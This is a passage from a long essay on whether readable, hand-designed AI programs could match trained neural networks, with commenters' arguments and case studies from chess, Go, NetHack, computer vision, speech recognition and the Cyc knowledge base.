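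The claim is also of limited use for AI safety, because the commenter expected networks to produce useful results sooner wherever people are free to use both approaches. A developer who chose the readable approach would fall behind competitors unless a law or an agreement restrained those competitors, or customers would pay extra for readability. Mortgage lenders might pay extra, but most chatbot users probably wouldn't.

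Designers today can study trained networks for ideas and hand much of the programming to coding agents, which are themselves trained networks. A readable program built with that help would be useful, but it would be poor evidence that people could have built one without trained networks.

### Whether a training run sets an upper bound

The original objector also thought the search would be manageable because "SGD manages it". Training does find a working algorithm, the objector argued, so finding one can't take more computation than a training run. And because training is a blind search, a designer who understood the domain theoretically should need far fewer steps. The objector acknowledged that the designer might still take longer in real time, because brains are slower than modern processors.

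If training a network takes T units of work and translating it into readable code takes R, then the least work needed to produce a readable program is at most T + R, because one option is to train the network and then translate it. Nobody knows how large R is for a big language model.

One method's speed doesn't limit how long another method takes. Gaussian elimination solves parity problems quickly, for example, but that doesn't make gradient descent any faster at them. Similarly, gradient descent's success on language doesn't put an upper limit on how long it would take a person to write an equivalent program by hand.

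The bound applies to a designer only if the designer carries out SGD. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁴ operations. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 quadrillion years, roughly two million times the age of the universe. If understanding the domain cut the number of steps by a factor of a billion, one person would still need 32 million years, but a million people who could divide the work perfectly would need 32 years. The saving might be much larger or smaller than a billion, and we can't estimate it from this argument. It is also unclear what to count as a step, since a brain does much unconscious computation for every deliberate thought.

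"Blind" is also a slightly misleading description of SGD. SGD doesn't use a theory of cats, but at every update backpropagation calculates, with little computation, how the loss changes with each weight. A designer who edits rules has no such gradient and has to make up for it with understanding.

Most of the difficulty is in the objector's condition that the designer works "given theoretical understanding of the domain". The time that hand design takes has two parts:

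time by hand = time to gain the understanding + time to write the program

The filter that finds bends in a graph takes a minute to write down because mathematicians had already developed the ideas behind it, which took much longer. Samuel could likewise take the features for his checkers program from books, because generations of players had worked out what mattered. No comparable book describes, in terms of brightness values, the features that distinguish cats from other animals.

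In terms of the parity example, the designer in the upper-bound argument already knows nearly all of the hidden bits. 1a3orn's doubts are about people who know none of them and have to find the representation before they can program it.

The designer's understanding would also have to include a vast number of facts about the world. The objector agreed with 1a3orn that most of the complexity is in the world, not in the agent. An AI might choose its actions by a fairly simple rule but have an enormous model of the world. In that case, a designer with a complete theory of reasoning would still not know the size of a playpen. A network learns such facts from its training data, but a designer has to enter them or write a program that collects them. A fair comparison with a training run includes that work.

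The objector conceded that networks are better for "blind development", when people know what an algorithm should do but have no idea how it should work. 1a3orn answered that coping with an unfamiliar domain is more or less what intelligence is, and gave the examples of octopuses that prank aquarium staff and ravens that solve strange puzzles.

This reply confuses what the builder doesn't know with what the finished system doesn't know. The people who invented elimination understood simultaneous equations thoroughly, and their method can find a hidden subset that none of them saw. A hand-designed program can therefore adapt to new problems if they belong to a family its designers understand. The obstacle is that nobody has described the family that includes every puzzle a raven might meet.

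The bound does cover training a network and then translating it, which is close to what 1a3orn recommends. 1a3orn compares present-day networks to the tables of planetary observations that the astronomer Tycho Brahe compiled in the late 1500s. A contemporary who dismissed the tables as inscrutable and looked for another way to understand the heavens would have rejected the data that Johannes Kepler used to find his laws. One commenter thought the comparison was weak because astronomers can't choose how planets move, while engineers can choose how to build an AI. If the comparison holds, readable programs would come after trained networks and depend on them.

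### Brains and decades of failed alternatives

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn argues that general intelligence probably requires a massive number of simple, uniform units connected together. 1a3orn imagines a universe in which this is a law of nature, and points out that it would look just like ours. Humans became intelligent by growing bigger brains, even though large heads made childbirth dangerous. Birds, which have to stay light, packed smaller neurons more tightly. Animals on distant branches of the evolutionary tree also became clever by enlarging their brains. Engineers spent decades on specialised systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating languages, and then networks that a student could build in their spare time overtook those systems within a handful of years.

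1a3orn says outright that this isn't proof, and asks anyone who disagrees to name something that a rival theory predicts.

The evidence from animals is weaker than it looks, because evolution works by small changes, each of which has to survive. A slightly larger brain can be slightly more useful, but half of a symbolic reasoning program would probably be useless to an animal. One commenter compared this with movement. Someone who had seen only animals might conclude that legs are the best way to travel over land. Wheels are often more efficient, but they are hard to grow on a body whose living parts must stay connected.

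Another commenter used probability to make the point that brains are strong evidence for 1a3orn's view only if they would be unlikely under the opposing view. Suppose the two views seem equally likely at first. If intelligence requires networks, evolved intelligence is certain to use them. If other designs are possible but hard to evolve, the chance that it uses networks might still be 90%. Observing brains then raises the probability of 1a3orn's view from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

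The objector added that a computer chip already consists of a massive number of simple, uniform transistors. Perhaps any general-purpose computing device has to be built that way. If so, the hardware meets the requirement, and the software running on it can take any form, including readable code.

Brains may not even be uniform. In a comment on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, Nathan Helm-Burger, who had studied the brain for years, pointed to the substantia nigra, which does a specific, hardwired job in the same place in different people and even in different species. 1a3orn replied that this structure is more than half a billion years old and that most animals that have had it were not very intelligent, whereas more intelligent animals have more of the flexible, undifferentiated tissue found in the cerebral cortex.

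Helm-Burger thought people overestimate that flexibility. If a neuron were the size of a house, with its inputs in San Diego and its output in Manhattan, it could shift either end by a few buildings but could never move the output to Washington. Genes lay down most of this long-distance wiring before birth. Another commenter objected that artificial networks also have fixed wiring and still learn very different functions by changing connection strengths.

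Even if Helm-Burger is right, brains aren't a model for good old-fashioned AI. Helm-Burger favoured building AI from large trained networks, connected in fixed ways through deliberately narrow channels, and thought this would work given enough time and resources. People would design the overall structure and training would fill in the parts, so this is a hybrid of the kind described earlier.

One reader cited AIXI in response to the claim that neither nature nor people have found any form of general intelligence other than networks of connected units. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computer program that could explain its observations, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and picks the action with the best expected result. The definition fits on a few lines and contains no network, but nobody can run AIXI because it needs infinite computation. It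 shows that general intelligence can be defined without mentioning connected units, but it is also an extreme example of 1a3orn's point that a solution can exist in a form nobody can use.

The engineering record is better evidence than brains, because engineers could deliberately try designs that evolution couldn't reach. How much it proves depends on how hard they tried. The post's figures, hundreds of thousands of hours on the older systems and millions of hours in all, are rhetorical rather than counted, but they give a scale. At 2,000 working hours a year, five million hours is 2,500 person-years, or 25 times the labour that went into Watson. A project with a thousand times Watson's labour would take 200 million hours. Failure after five million hours is therefore what we would expect if readable general intelligence needed that much work, but also if the labour grew exponentially and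 no budget were ever enough.

The student's network gives a rough ratio for particular tasks. If it took 200 hours to build and beat a hand-designed system that had taken 200,000, hand design was at least 1,000 times slower on that task by that count. The true ratio is smaller, because the 200 hours leave out the computation and the work of the people who labelled the training pictures and wrote the software. How much the hand-built systems improved with extra work is more useful evidence. Steady gains for each additional year of labour would suggest that hand design is slower by a large but fixed factor, while gains that shrank towards nothing would suggest that the labour needed grows exponentially.

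## Hand-built game programs: chess, Go and NetHack

Chess provides the best record of how much a hand-built system improves with each extra year of work. Programmers improved hand-written evaluation functions for decades and measured the results in rating points, until a trained network replaced the hand-written function inside the same program. Hand-written programs did much worse in Go. In NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game, they beat trained networks as recently as 2021.

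### Scoring a chess position by hand

Suppose each side has a queen, a rook and a knight. White's king is on g1, behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, with two more pawns on a2 and b2. Black's king is on g8, with pawns on f7, f6 and h7 nearby and three more on a7, b7 and c7. Black is a pawn ahead, but Black's g-pawn has captured something on f6, leaving a gap in front of the king.

A simple hand-written evaluation function might score the position like this, in hundredths of a pawn:

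| Term | White | Black | White minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen (900), rook (500) and knight (300) | 1,700 | 1,700 | 0 |
| Pawns, 100 each | 500 | 600 | −100 |
| Second pawn on the same file (column), −20 | 0 | −20 | +20 |
| Pawns with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file, −15 each | 0 | −45 | +45 |
| File in front of the king with no friendly pawn, −50 | 0 | −50 | +50 |
| Total | 2,200 | 2,185 | +15 |

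The function slightly prefers White, despite the missing pawn. A designer who disagrees can see exactly which numbers to question.

An exposed king matters less when few pieces remain to attack it. Many programs therefore keep two sets of weights, one for the middle of the game and one for the end, and blend them as pieces leave the board. If the penalty for the gap falls to 25 in the example, the total becomes −10, a score that favors Black. The Chessprogramming wiki lists this "tapered" evaluation as part of the old hand-written function in Stockfish, a free program that has long been among the strongest in the world.

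### What search adds

The function above would still count White's queen as 900 even if Black were about to capture it. Search fixes this by trying White's moves, then Black's replies, and so on, and applying the function only to the position at the end of each line. It assumes that each player will choose their best move.

Alpha-beta search does this without examining every line. Suppose the program has established that one move guarantees White a score of +15. It starts on a second move and finds that Black can reply by winning a knight, which leaves −285. It can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies, because Black would choose one of them only if it were even worse for White. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead (three by each player) means examining 1.8 billion lines. Alpha-beta search needs only about 86,000 if it examines the best moves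 first.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined alpha-beta search with a hand-built evaluation function of about 8,000 features. It had 480 special-purpose chips and could examine up to 200 million positions a second. Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, so commentators who say Deep Blue used it are mistaken. Feng-hsiung Hsu had started work on the machine's first predecessor in 1985, so the win took a small team about 12 years. The team also needed a lot of hardware and the help of a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, who could say what was wrong with the machine's play and helped the engineers improve the evaluation.

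### Testing each change over thousands of games

A chess programmer can rarely tell from the code whether a new term helps. Stockfish's developers test changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays the new version against the old one, and measure the difference in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, but a player rated three points above should score only 50.4%.

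Small differences like this take a very large number of games to detect. Stockfish's *Releases* page records one test of a small change to the search, in which the new version won 6,564 games, lost 6,305 and drew 13,267. That is a lead of about 3.4 Elo points, or half a percentage point in the score. Over 1,000 games, luck alone typically shifts the score by about 1.1 percentage points, so a match that short could not have reliably detected the improvement. Over all 26,136 games, the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points. A further test of the same change took 52,968 games. Even at a minute per game, the two tests would take one processor core 55 days.

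Developers treated evaluation terms the same way. Stockfish's notes for version 12 describe the old evaluation as a function of chess concepts that experts wrote by hand, then tested and tuned on Fishtest. Developers could also tune many numbers together with a random search, like the evolution strategies described earlier, that scored altered versions by playing them against each other.

People therefore chose the features, while computers did much of the work of setting the weights, as in Samuel's checkers program. Hand design in chess used a great deal of computation as well as labour, so we can't infer from its results how well people would have done with labour alone.

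### The network that took over

According to Stockfish's blog, the developers added a neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") alongside the hand-written function on 6 August 2020. The idea came from shogi, or Japanese chess. The network replaced only the scoring of positions, and alpha-beta search still chose the moves.

NNUE's inputs are plain facts such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f6". The first version had about 41,000 such inputs, each with 256 weights in the first layer, or more than 10 million weights in total. Nobody programmed in a definition of a doubled pawn or an exposed king.

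A program that examines millions of positions a second doesn't have time to run an ordinary network on each one. NNUE saves work because consecutive positions are nearly the same. With all the pieces on the board, 30 facts are true from each player's point of view, and the first layer adds up 30 sets of 256 weights. When a knight moves, one fact stops being true and another becomes true, so the program subtracts one set of weights and adds another instead of starting again. Only a king move changes all the facts for one player.

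The network was still slower than the hand-written function. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version of Stockfish examined half as many positions per second but was about 100 Elo points stronger.

The hand-written function also helped to train its replacement. The first networks learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had already scored, largely by searching ahead with the old function. A score from searching several moves ahead contains more information than the function's score for the position alone. The network learned to estimate the result of that search without doing it, and Stockfish could then use those estimates to search further ahead.

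For a while Stockfish used both a neural network and its hand-written evaluation function. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that from August 2020 the program applied the network to positions with roughly equal material and the faster hand-written function to lopsided ones, which gained about 20 points. But the developers stopped improving the old function, and in July 2023 they deleted it. Their explanation, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, calls the function "probably the best of its class" but unimportant to the program's strength, although it made up roughly a quarter of the code. The page for that month's build, *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), lists a loss of 2.35 points from the deletion. The first official release without the function was Stockfish 16.1, in 2024.

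### How many years of hand design the jump was worth

Stockfish 12, the first release with the neural network, came out in September 2020. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts it about 130 Elo points ahead of version 11. A forum thread, *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?*, quotes a test of nearly 50,000 games in which the lead was 130.4 points. Version 12 won 20,008 of these games and lost 2,129.

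Stockfish's rate of progress before the network is harder to establish. In their 2021 notes for version 14, its developers report a gain of at least 400 points over version 7, or about 80 a year for five years. That total includes the 130 points from the network and at least 35 from version 13. Subtracting both from 400 leaves about 235. Versions 7 and 11 came out four years apart, so if the total was close to 400, earlier progress was at most about 59 points a year. If version 14 added another 35 points, the figure falls to 50.

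At 50 to 59 points a year, 130 points is a little over two years of progress. But the yearly gains came from better search as well as better evaluation, and the releases don't separate the two. If half the gains came from evaluation, the network was worth four to five years of work on hand-written features. Some of the 130 points came from other changes made in 2020, so these estimates are somewhat too long.

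| Assumption about earlier progress | Points a year | Years equal to 130 points |
|---|---|---|
| Official average, including the jump | 80 | 1.6 |
| Jump and version 13 removed | 59 | 2.2 |
| A similar gain for version 14 also removed | 50 | 2.6 |
| As above, with half the gain due to evaluation | 25 | 5.2 |

This is a modest delay. Stockfish was still improving steadily with extra work when its developers added the neural network, so they hadn't obviously reached a limit. But they could test each idea over thousands of games and learn from decades of earlier programs.

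The gap has probably grown since. By 2021, Stockfish's developers could train a good network in a couple of hours. Version 16.1 gained up to 27 points over its predecessor, Stockfish 18 up to 46, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, up to 44. These gains reflect better search as well as better networks. One user in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* tested version 16 with its network switched off and found it 30 to 40 points stronger in fast games than the last version before the network was added, and still among the 15 or so strongest programs. The developers had frozen the old evaluation function, so the gain presumably came from better search.

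People also still contribute features. The designers of Stockfish 18 gave its network extra inputs that describe threats, and the network learns how to use them during training.

### AlphaZero's four hours

The most famous comparison between training and hand design is between AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, and the hand-built chess engine Stockfish 8. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and random weights, and learned by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues reported that it overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of training. Stockfish was then about eight years old, so AlphaZero reached its level about 17,000 times faster in calendar time.

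That ratio depends heavily on hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation neural-network chips to generate the games and a smaller number of newer chips to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, so a single chip would have needed more than two years. The four hours also exclude the time DeepMind's researchers spent designing AlphaZero, and Stockfish's age excludes the work on earlier programs it drew on.

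In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish that Silver and colleagues reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. That is a lead of about 52 Elo points, or roughly one year of Stockfish's progress at the time. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero's network evaluated positions well enough to make up for the thousandfold difference in speed. NNUE improved Stockfish's evaluation while still allowing it to search tens of millions of positions a second.

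### Go: where experts couldn't write it down

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Every stone is identical, so Go has no equivalent of counting a queen as nine pawns. A stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on stones on the other side of the board. Strong players talk about "thickness" and "good shape", but they can't define these precisely enough for a program to measure them reliably.

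Programmers tried for decades to write strong Go programs by hand. David Fotland started work on the program that became *The Many Faces of Go* in the early 1980s. Programs like this one combined libraries of patterns with small searches to decide whether particular groups of stones would survive. In 1998, a year after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Martin Müller, a strong amateur, beat *The Many Faces of Go* after giving it a head start of 29 stones. The usual maximum between human players is nine.

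Go programs couldn't make up for an unreliable evaluation function by searching deeper. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so even an ideal alpha-beta search has to examine about 31 million lines to look six moves ahead, over 360 times as many as in chess. The program still has to evaluate the position at the end of each line with the same unreliable function.

Monte Carlo tree search largely avoided the need for a hand-written evaluation function. To score a position, the program finishes the game many times with random or nearly random moves and counts how often each side wins. The rules determine the winner of a finished game, so programmers don't have to define what a good arrangement of stones looks like. The estimated winning rate is typically off by about five percentage points with 100 random games and half a point with 10,000. The program then plays more of its simulated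 games from the moves that have done well so far.

Go programs improved quickly after Coulom's *Crazy Stone* introduced the method in 2006. In 2008 *MoGo*, running on 800 processor cores, was given a nine-stone head start and beat a professional. In 2013 *Crazy Stone* beat another professional with a four-stone head start. These programs still used some hand-written knowledge, such as small patterns that made the random games more sensible, but random play had replaced hand-written evaluation, which had worked badly.

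Neural networks closed the rest of the gap. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 with no head start, and beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 the following year. Its developers first trained a network to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from strong players' games, then improved it through self-play. The network learned to recognise good moves that nobody had managed to describe in code. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against *Pachi*, a good program that simulated 100,000 games for every move.

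Hand design did much worse at Go than at chess. More labour improved the hand-written programs, but so slowly that after more than 20 years they still played at a weak amateur level. We would expect this if the labour needed grew exponentially, but few people worked on Go, and a much larger effort might have done better.

### NetHack: where the rules won

NetHack generates a new random dungeon for every game. To win, or "ascend", the player has to descend about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and get out again. The game has hundreds of kinds of monster and object, a win can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and death is permanent.

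The 2021 NetHack Challenge, held at the AI conference NeurIPS, let teams enter either hand-written programs or trained networks. The organisers tested each finalist on thousands of games with changing characters, and hand-written programs took the top three places. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best hand-written program had a median score nearly three times that of the best neural entry. The highest score in any single game by a hand-written program was five times the highest by a neural entry. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a more than fourfold difference in median score. This larger figure may come from a comparison with purely neural entries, because RAPH, the winner of the neural category, was a hybrid. Its team trained a network to fight monsters but wrote the rules for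 exploring, eating and deciding when to fight.

The winning program, AutoAscend, chose among strategies in order of priority. It would explore a level until it noticed a monster, then switch to fighting, then switch again if it needed urgent healing. In a fight it scored 34 possible actions and took the one with the highest score. Its rules for food, as Hambro and colleagues reproduce them, show how readable the program was:

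1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until full.
2. If there are none and the character is hungry, eat stored rations.
3. If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

A network that learns by trial and error has to learn all this from the score, whereas AutoAscend's programmers could draw on decades of advice from human players. Praying saves a starving character only in the right circumstances, and the benefit shows up much later, so it is hard to identify which of thousands of earlier actions led to it. Team KakaoBrain trained its network for ten billion steps, with separate versions for several difficult characters. At the team's reported speed of 100,000 frames a second, each version would have taken about 28 hours on 16 graphics processors.

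AutoAscend was still far from mastering the game. Its median score was 5,300, while human players who win average almost seven million. The score is an imperfect guide to progress, because some teams protected it by keeping their characters near the surface or ending games early. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) therefore also uses a measure based on how often human players go on to win after reaching a given dungeon level and experience level.

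Piterbarg and colleagues then tried to transfer AutoAscend's skill to a network. They generated a large collection of its games, recorded which strategy it was using at each moment, and trained networks to imitate it. Their best network beat earlier purely neural ones by 127% in median score when it learned only from recordings, and by 25% when it could also practise. It still fell well short of the best hand-written programs, and making the networks larger wasn't enough to close the gap. Chess turned out differently because Stockfish's network learned from the results of a search and then had a search to support it, while the networks imitating AutoAscend had only recordings of what it did.

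### NetHack in 2026

Hand-written programs had occasionally won NetHack before the contest, but with help from loopholes. According to *LuckyMera* (2023), BotHack was the first hand-written program to win, and it relied mostly on an exploit that no longer works. SWAGGINZZZ won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers.

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on a public server on its third attempt. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this was the first win by a language model. Astra had written its own software for reading the screen, handling tedious actions and keeping notes. It played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, and won after 37,140 turns.

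Average results are lower. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let several language models play repeatedly and revise their notes and tools between rounds. Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. The other models finished below 2,000, a poor score in a game that another model had already won. AutoAscend's 5,300 is a median over a different set of games and characters, so these figures don't show whether it is stronger than Opus 5.5.

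Language models can read the NetHack players' wiki, an advantage that the networks of 2021 lacked. Hambro and colleagues noted that it was unclear how to give a trained network the wiki's advice. Hand-written programs won the contest partly because, at the time, only their programmers could use what people had written about the game.

### Named features and the reach of search

In chess, experts could name most of the important features, and search made up for many of the mistakes in the evaluation. A common rule of thumb is that doubling a chess program's speed adds 50 to 70 rating points, with smaller gains at the highest level. By that rule, the old evaluation would have needed roughly four to six times as much computation per move, a large but feasible increase, to recover the 130 points it lost by in 2020.

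The same approach fails in Go because experts couldn't define the features and each extra move of search takes far more computation than in chess. Even in the best case for alpha-beta search, looking one move further multiplies the work by about 16 in Go, compared with about six in chess.

NetHack experts could state useful rules, but a program can't search far ahead in an ordinary game because most of the dungeon is hidden and many events are random. It also can't undo a fatal mistake. Explicit strategies were therefore unusually valuable, and the game becomes much easier for a program that is allowed to retry. The software-testing company Antithesis built a system that explores many possible continuations of the same dungeon. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that the system finds a winning path in nearly 80% of dungeons within five minutes. Search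 on that scale can make up for quite crude rules, but it requires an environment where a failed attempt has no lasting consequences.

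## Hand-built vision, language and common-sense knowledge

People worked on hand-built vision and language programs for decades, but with less success than in chess. A chess program can try moves and score finished games. Search of this kind is little help in recognising a photograph, so a hand-built vision system is limited by the features its designers chose. Programs that handle language have the same difficulty and also need facts about the world.

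### From pixels to 128 numbers

Vision researchers mostly gave up on defining things like pointed ears in terms of brightness values and instead designed general-purpose methods for describing small patches of an image. One of the most widely used was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe introduced in 1999.

SIFT describes a patch by the directions in which its brightness changes. Suppose the pixel to the right of a given pixel has brightness 0.7 and the one to the left 0.4, while the one above has 0.8 and the one below 0.4. Brightness rises by 0.3 from left to right and by 0.4 from bottom to top, so:

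strength of the change = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5

direction of the change = 53° above the horizontal

The program repeats this for every pixel in a 16-by-16 patch. It divides the patch into 16 small squares and keeps eight totals for each square, one for each direction (0°, 45°, 90° and so on). The example pixel adds 0.41 to its square's total for 45° and 0.09 to the total for 90°, because 53° is much closer to 45°. The full method also shares each pixel's amount among neighbouring squares and gives more weight to pixels near the centre. With eight totals for each of the 16 squares, the program describes the patch with 128 numbers.

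The program then divides all 128 numbers by their overall size. Like every other step, this one has a purpose that its designer could state. If brighter light doubles every brightness value, the totals double too, and the division cancels the change. Shifting the cat by a pixel leaves most of the brightness changes in the same squares, so the numbers stay almost the same. Lowe's original version also measured directions relative to the strongest one in the patch, so a tilted head got much the same description as an upright one.

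The program still has to decide from the patches whether the picture shows a cat. In the earlier 100-by-100 example, a patch every four pixels gives 484 patches and about 62,000 numbers. Designers typically had a program sort patches from many training pictures into, say, 1,000 common types, known as "visual words", and then count how often each type occurred in a new picture. A weighted sum of the 1,000 counts gave the answer, and the computer learned the weights from labelled pictures. The result was less readable than Samuel's checkers formula because nobody had named the visual words, and word 618, for example, might respond to fur or to carpet.

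### ImageNet in 2012

The ImageNet contest gave every team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and the error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Best entry with hand-designed features | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | – |
| 2012 | 26.2% | 15.3% |

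The hand-designed entry in the last row came from the University of Tokyo and combined SIFT with three other descriptors. The network came from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. It had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. The winning entry averaged several such networks, some of them trained on extra ImageNet pictures. The extra pictures explain little of the gap, since the error without them was 16.4%.

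The hand-designed entries had improved by two percentage points in two years. At that rate they would have needed another 11 years to reach an error rate of 15.3%, and by 2015 the best networks were below 4%. Two years is too short to tell whether the hand-designed entries had reached a limit or only paused, but they weren't improving steadily, as Stockfish did before it added a neural network.

The first layer of the Toronto group's network consisted mostly of detectors for edges at various angles and for patches of colour. SIFT starts with something very similar, so people had already designed the first layer well by hand. They didn't know which combinations of edges to compute next. The network learned those combinations in its later layers.

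### Speech: replacing one part

In speech recognition, as in Stockfish, a neural network at first replaced one part of an existing system. Older systems described sound with hand-designed features, such as the energy in frequency bands spaced to resemble human hearing. They also had a pronunciation dictionary and a statistical model that scored how well each stretch of audio matched each speech sound.

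In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu replaced the statistical scoring with a deep network. On recorded telephone conversations, the share of words the system got wrong fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, with both versions trained on the same 309 hours of speech. The older method reached 18.6% with 2,000 hours, about six and a half times as much data. The older model had also learned from recordings, so this compares two kinds of training more than it compares training with hand-written rules.

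### What an entry in Cyc looks like

The longest trial of hand design was in common-sense knowledge. Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984, hoping to supply the sort of fact a translator needs, such as that a box won't fit inside a fountain pen. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, used nearly the same example to explain the project's purpose. Lenat planned for people to enter the first million or so rules by hand, which would let the program read ordinary text and learn the rest largely by itself.

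Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, based their early estimate of the effort on a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most a paragraph long. One person could enter about a paragraph a day, so the work would take 150 person-years at 200 working days a year. Each article also depended on common-sense knowledge that its writer had taken for granted. In 1985 a typical article required dozens of new common-sense entries, but the team guessed that the number would settle at about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles.

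Cyc's staff later concentrated on the unstated knowledge. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader knows that the wet head belongs to the horse, because barns don't have heads. A Cyc employee would turn this into a rule and make it as general as possible, perhaps "animals have heads". Further entries would record that an animal normally has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it. In Cyc's logical language, the rule that people love their children has roughly this form:

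if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y

Most of Cyc's rules are true only by default, and a more specific rule can override a general one. Every rule also belongs to one or more contexts, so Cyc can list several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and still conclude that there are none in the real world.

The staff first gave each rule a numerical degree of certainty. Lenat reports that this became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The staff then switched to stating that one rule is more likely to hold than another. Gradient descent and Stockfish's tuning avoid this problem because a program adjusts all the numbers together against one measure of success.

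### How Cyc draws a conclusion

Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks Cyc whether the person is smiling. Lenat and Marcus work through the answer with six rules. In outline:

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves her.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that she walked.
3. A first step is a significant achievement.
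4. People are happy when someone they love achieves something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

The program finds this argument by assuming that the person isn't smiling, then combining rules until it reaches a contradiction. It can print every step as its explanation.

The logic is sound, but the rules are only usually true. If each of the six rules holds 95% of the time and the exceptions are independent, the argument holds about 74% of the time. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step were 99% reliable, such an argument would be right only about 37% of the time, unless other rules caught the exceptions. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against a conclusion and uses further rules to choose between them.

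Speed was a harder problem. Cyc's general theorem prover could in principle apply any of its rules, but it was so slow that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Lenat's team eventually switched it off. Cyc relies instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, up from 20 in 1989, which people also had to design. One handles relations that form chains, such as location. It works out in advance everything that contains Austin, so it needs only one lookup to answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way.

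### Forty years of entries

| Date | Person-years | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 estimate | 150 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles |
| 1995 | 100 | about 1 million rules |
| About 2002 | 600 | not given |
| 2023 | 2,000 | tens of millions of entries |

The 1995 figures come from Lenat, and the 2023 figures from Lenat and Marcus. The figure of 600 person-years comes from Stanford Magazine, which also reports a cost of $60 million. The final total is 13 times the early estimate, but the staff had changed what they were entering, so the two figures don't measure the same job.

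The number of rules Lenat thought necessary also grew, from one million to two million and then to four million, according to WIRED's 1994 interview *CYC-O*. Another 20 to 40 million items of general knowledge were to follow over the next decade.

Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The labour figure matches Lenat and Marcus's description of a project of 50 people over four decades. The cost is less certain. Cycorp, the company Lenat set up to develop Cyc, reports spending $100 million in the project's first decade and "hundreds of millions" overall. Liu's figures and Stanford Magazine's both work out at $100,000 per person-year, a believable cost for skilled staff. Dividing Cycorp's $100 million by Lenat's 100 person-years gives $1 million per person-year. The lower cost figures seem more likely for the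 early years, unless Cycorp's total includes other kinds of spending.

Cyc did have real uses. By 1995 a prototype could check a personnel database for impossible entries, such as employees hired before they were born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type a request in English, and Cyc would explain its choices. In another project with the clinic, Cyc looked for chains of cause and effect linking a genetic mutation to a disease. One chain predicted that patients with early osteoporosis would also have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records.

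Cyc never became a program that learns the rest by reading. Lenat expected this to begin in the mid-1990s, but in 2023 he and Marcus were still describing knowledge entry by hand, with software to speed it up. They conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, and that the system handled English less well than the chatbots of the time. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. But Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) report in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that researchers still want a general store of knowledge like the one Lenat set out to build.

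### Why each new rule covers less than the last

The usual explanation for results like these is that the frequency of useful facts and features follows a power law. A few come up constantly, many now and then, and a vast number very rarely. Designers start with the most useful rules, so each later rule helps in fewer cases.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give this idea a mathematical form. They suppose that a task such as predicting text breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. If we rank these from most to least used, the share of cases that depend on the k-th one is proportional to

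1 / k^(1+α)

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the shares fall. Adding up the shares of everything beyond the first n pieces gives approximately

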